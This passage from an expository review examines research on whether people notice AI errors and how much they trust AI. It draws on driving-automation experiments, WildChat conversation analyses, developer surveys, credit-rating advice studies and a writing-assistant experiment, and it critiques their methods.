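Tang and colleagues then calculated how much each driver's gaze, sensitivity to hazards and reaction time changed between the two cars. The changes were almost unrelated, with no correlation stronger than 0.14. For example, drivers who looked at the instruments much more in the semi-automated car did not improve correspondingly more at detecting hazards. Tang and colleagues conclude that the three measures capture different aspects of how people adjust to automation, rather than a single level of trust.

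This may be right, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. With 30 people, an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.5. Each car also had only five real failures, so missing one hazard could change a driver's sensitivity score considerably. Such imprecise scores would have weakened the correlations.

The gaze measure is also hard to interpret as a sign of doubt. Tang and colleagues told drivers to monitor the semi-automated car on a tablet beside the instrument panel, but showed information about the fully automated car on the windscreen. Drivers may have looked towards the instruments because of the display's position or their instructions. To link gaze to recognising errors, researchers would need to compare how the same person looks at the same display when the system is right and when it is wrong.

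Tang and colleagues also measured pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupils were wider in both automated cars than in manual driving. They were slightly wider in the fully automated car than in the one drivers had to monitor, though this difference could have been due to chance. If the widening reflected the effort of watching for errors, pupils should have been widest in the car drivers had to monitor. Pupils also react to light, and the two cars had different displays.

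Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau mention response times and mouse movements as other possible measures of doubt. In a mouse-tracking experiment, people move the cursor from a starting point to one of two buttons, such as "accept" and "reject". If the path to "accept" first bends towards "reject", the person may have been drawn to both options. Peters and colleagues note that these measures lack the formal theory behind C and w. But every decision has its own response time and mouse path, so researchers can examine doubts about a particular answer.

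Both measures have the same problem as the wildlife volunteer's extra seconds, because people also hesitate over difficult cases when the AI is right. Researchers can control for difficulty by showing all participants the same photograph but giving half of them the right label and the other half the wrong one.

Slow responses are more informative when people accept a wrong label than when they reject one, because rejecting it already shows that they doubted it. If people take longer to accept "fox" for a photograph of a dog than for an equally difficult photograph of a fox, they may have sensed the error and gone along with the AI anyway.

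The delay would not show that the doubt was unconscious, because someone who hesitates for a second may be deliberately comparing the animal's ears with those of a fox. Researchers would also have to ask people how sure they were of each label they accepted. If people were slower to accept wrong labels than right ones even when they reported the same confidence in both, that would be evidence of doubt they could not report.

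## Surveys and records of AI in everyday use

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the questions and knows which of the AI's answers are wrong. People who use AI for their own purposes ask their own questions and often never find out whether an answer was right. They can also rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up, which few experiments allow. Evidence on whether they notice errors comes from records of conversations, surveys of people who use AI at work, and studies that follow the same people for weeks.

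### Failures that users do not mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their anonymised conversations. Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. For example, the AI may confidently state a falsehood that the user accepts, or answer a different question from the one the user had in mind.

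They found failures in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 requests from the same collection, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user read the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether people notice the errors of newer models.

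In *A paradox of AI fluency* (April 2026), Potts and Sudhof compared users with different levels of skill. They sampled about 1,000 WildChat conversations for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. They then excluded two large groups of unusual conversations, including thousands of variations on a single viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney, which left 20,969 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded each conversation for 17 signs of skill, such as refining a request over several messages, and seven signs of a lack of skill, such as passive acceptance. It then rated the user's skill in that conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. To find failures, three other models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then used these tags to decide whether a failure had occurred and whether it was visible.

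The table shows the results for the least and most skilled users. The last row multiplies the first two.

| | Minimal skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure | 21% | 14% |

The most skilled users had more failures overall, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to harder tasks. These users' tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users.

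The contrast between 86% and 22% exaggerates how much less the skilled users missed. Out of 100 conversations, skilled users had about 14 with an invisible failure, and the least skilled had about 21. The percentages differ so much mainly because skilled users also had many visible failures. Mixed failures made up most of the remainder for skilled users, and including them brings the totals to about 26 conversations for skilled users and 21 for the least skilled. Skilled users may still be better at noticing errors, since their tasks were harder, but the records do not show that they missed fewer.

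The two codings also overlap. Passive acceptance was the strongest sign of minimal or low skill, and a failure counts as invisible when the user does not react to it. When someone accepts a wrong answer without comment, the models are therefore likely to label the user as low-skilled and the failure as invisible. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visible failures after they controlled for conversation length, task complexity and subject. Those controls cannot remove the overlap, because the models judged skill and visibility from the same messages.

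The models used frustration as one signal of failure, so a user who wrongly objected to a correct answer could have led them to record a success as a visible failure. This would inflate the failure rate of people who push back often.

It is hard to know how accurate the coding was. In a test on 10,000 conversations for the earlier paper, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their decisions about failures when given only the tags, and on 86% when given only the conversations. But two models that rely on the same tags will also share any mistakes in them, so both may report a failure if the tags describe a correct answer as false.

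### What a user's silence can mean

A chat record shows whether a user objected to an error, but not whether the user noticed it and said nothing. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong answer and 40 of them notice. Of those 40, 10 might complain and 30 might leave to look elsewhere. The record would then show 10 conversations with a complaint and 90 without one, just as it would if only 10 people had noticed and all of them had complained.

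The most common kind of invisible failure in both samples was what Potts and Sudhof call the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed or saying why. Some of these users may have believed a false answer, while others may have left because they recognised it as false.

Many users also had no real opportunity to object, since in 63% of the 100,000 conversations the user sent only one message and the record ends with the AI's first answer. In conversations where the user sent more than one message, 50% of failures were invisible, rather than 79%. Even in these longer conversations, users had little reason to tell a chatbot about an error unless they wanted it to try again.

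### Surveys of software developers

Researchers can use surveys to ask people what they do after a conversation with AI ends. Programmers are useful to study because they use AI heavily and can often test its output by running it. Software development had the strongest association with visible failures among the ten most common subjects in the 100,000 conversations.

Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, asked developers about their use of AI, their trust in it and their checking. According to Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), over 1,100 people responded. All of them had used AI at work in the past year. The Japanese news article @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) gives the main figures:

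- 72% used AI coding tools every day.
- 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly.
- 48% always checked such code before committing it, which means saving it to the project's official history.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of respondents neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it (96% + 52% − 100%). This is not necessarily careless, because even a developer who expects 99 out of 100 AI-written functions to work does not fully trust the AI. The need for checking also depends on the project. Of the respondents, 88% used AI for prototypes, where an error may do little harm, and 58% used it for mission-critical services.

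The answers about checking are self-reported, and "always" could mean anything from a quick look to a full set of tests. Sonar also has a commercial interest in showing that companies need to check their code more.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran a much larger survey, which received over 49,000 responses from 177 countries, according to its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 47.1% of the 33,662 people who answered the question "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" chose "daily". ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents said they distrusted the accuracy of these tools and 33% said they trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly.

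People who used AI more often also trusted it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Trust may have led people to use AI more, or practice may have taught them to get better results from it.

In a later, shorter survey by Stack Overflow, only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% used it with technical documentation. People who use both can notice when the AI's answer contradicts the documentation, but they may not compare the two.

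In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, published on 6 October, almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that the survey had 30,903 valid responses, collected between 23 June and 5 August. Of the 17,464 people who answered the question about use, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own). TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that another 17.2% used no AI tools.

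These answers suggest that many developers trust AI with some tasks and not with others. They do not show whether trust rose or fell after 2025, because trusting an AI to be accurate differs from trusting it provided one can check it.

Our World in Data notes that the question about use also changed from the respondent's "development process" to their "role at work". It adds that the respondents are not a random sample, because people who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now ask an AI instead of visiting the site may therefore be under-represented, and they may well trust AI more.

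### When it makes sense to use a tool one distrusts

Using an AI every day while distrusting it can look inconsistent, but it may be sensible if checking is quick. Suppose a programmer needs t minutes to write a function alone and a minutes to get and check the AI's version. The AI's version is right with probability p, and if it is wrong, the programmer writes the function alone after all. The average time with the AI is then

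a + (1 − p) × t

This is less than t whenever a is less than p × t.

If a programmer takes 30 minutes to write a function by hand and ten minutes to get and check the AI's version, and the AI is right 60% of the time, the average time with the AI is 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 minutes. That saves eight minutes per function, and the AI would save time as long as it was right more than a third of the time. If getting and checking its version took 20 minutes, the average would rise to 32 minutes, which is longer than writing the function by hand.

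The calculation assumes that checking catches every error. If it missed a quarter of them, one function in ten would be faulty, and a single security flaw could far outweigh the time saved. A quick look is a poor way to check code that looks right but is unreliable, and @IT reports that 61% of developers in Sonar's survey said AI often produces such code.

A programmer who runs the same tests on every piece of code needs a sense of when to doubt the AI only for errors that the tests miss. The 52% who do not always check have to decide which code to check. They could follow an explicit rule, such as testing everything that handles payments, or check whatever looks odd to them. In the second case, their intuition determines which errors they could find.

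### Two months of credit ratings

Surveys and chat records rarely show how one person's use of AI changes with experience. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Management Studies*) reports six studies that examined this. In three sessions, participants estimated companies' credit ratings, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their estimates.

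*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, a 2022 conference paper by the same team (Lee, Woo and colleagues), describes such an experiment in detail. Over about two months, 257 business students in South Korea rated 30 real companies on a 20-grade scale, ten per session. The students and the AI had the same 18 kinds of information about each company, such as its assets and annual sales. The students saw their overall performance after each session, but did not learn during it whether any particular rating was right.

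In the six studies, participants' first estimates grew closer to the AI's over time. The Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, a summary by the researchers, adds that accuracy improved and people came to depend more on the advice. But most final ratings still lay between the person's own estimate and the AI's. When the two were far apart, people were more likely to revise their estimate, but they moved a smaller fraction of the way. For instance, someone might move one grade towards advice two grades away, but only two grades towards advice six grades away.

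The convergence does not prove that people learned to think like the AI, because the AI was more accurate and anyone who got better at rating companies would tend to move closer to its ratings. Suppose a company's true rating is 10 and the AI rates it 11. If a student's first estimate for such companies improves from 15 to 12, the student's gap from the AI shrinks from four grades to one, even if the student has learned nothing about the AI.

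Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at cases in which the AI was badly wrong. If experienced participants' first estimates moved towards the AI's in those cases, and so away from the true rating, the participants would be imitating it. Imitation would make the AI's errors harder to notice, because people who get no feedback often judge an AI by whether it agrees with them, and agreement is no evidence that the AI is right if their first impression comes from it.

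The summary describes the participants' growing reliance as growing trust, but this is based on their adjustments, and the summary reports no trust ratings. The conference paper states that it did not measure psychological states such as confidence. Since ratings and choices can change separately, the participants may have relied on the AI more without trusting it more. *The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI*, another credit-rating experiment that followed people over time, found that participants' own performance influenced their trust in the AI.

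Participants in the 2022 experiment revised their estimate after seeing the AI's advice in only 2,520 of 7,710 decisions (33%). Those who moved closer to the advice tended to be more accurate, as one would expect when the AI's estimates are better than theirs. This does not show that they could recognise the AI's errors, and feedback on a session as a whole would not have taught them which pieces of advice to reject.

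As in real work, the companies and their data were real and the decisions extended over weeks. But no loan depended on the ratings, only a bonus of up to 100,000 won, about $90 at the time. The researchers had removed the companies' names, so the students could not look them up. A bank's credit analyst can investigate a surprising recommendation, but may wait years to learn whether the company defaults. The researchers repeated the study with full-time employees and found broadly similar results, so the students' inexperience was probably not the main reason for their caution.

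### What each method misses

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a function and feels that something is wrong with the answer. She closes the chat without replying, rewrites two lines, and the code works. The chat record would contain an invisible failure, even though she noticed the error. In a survey, she could report that she checks AI-written code, but not how many errors she has missed. A study like the credit-rating studies would record her correction and whether it was right, but not whether she had a reason for it or only a feeling.

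Researchers can detect some silent corrections by comparing the AI's output with what people finally use. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Use to Oversight*, a laboratory study of an everyday task. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter under time pressure, using an assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. One group saw a video about how to use the assistant, and the other also learned how it worked.

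The group that knew how the assistant worked found it easier to use but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system better may have made this group trust it too much. The result needs repeating, because the difference was in the opposite direction in a pilot study with eight people. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% for the others.

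The finished letters show which mistakes survived, but not whether the writers had noticed them.

Even records from professional work, where experts sometimes override an AI and later learn the truth, can be one-sided. Suppose a hospital logs every scan on which a doctor overrules an AI, along with the result of any biopsy. A biopsy will usually show who was right if the doctor suspects a tumour that the AI didn't find, but the patient may never have one if the doctor dismisses a tumour that the AI reported. The log would contain many of the doctor's correct doubts about the AI's negative findings, but few of the warnings the doctor wrongly dismissed. It would also omit tumours that both overlooked. Later scans could reveal some of these cases, but the hospital would know whether the doctor had any doubts only if it had recorded them at the time.
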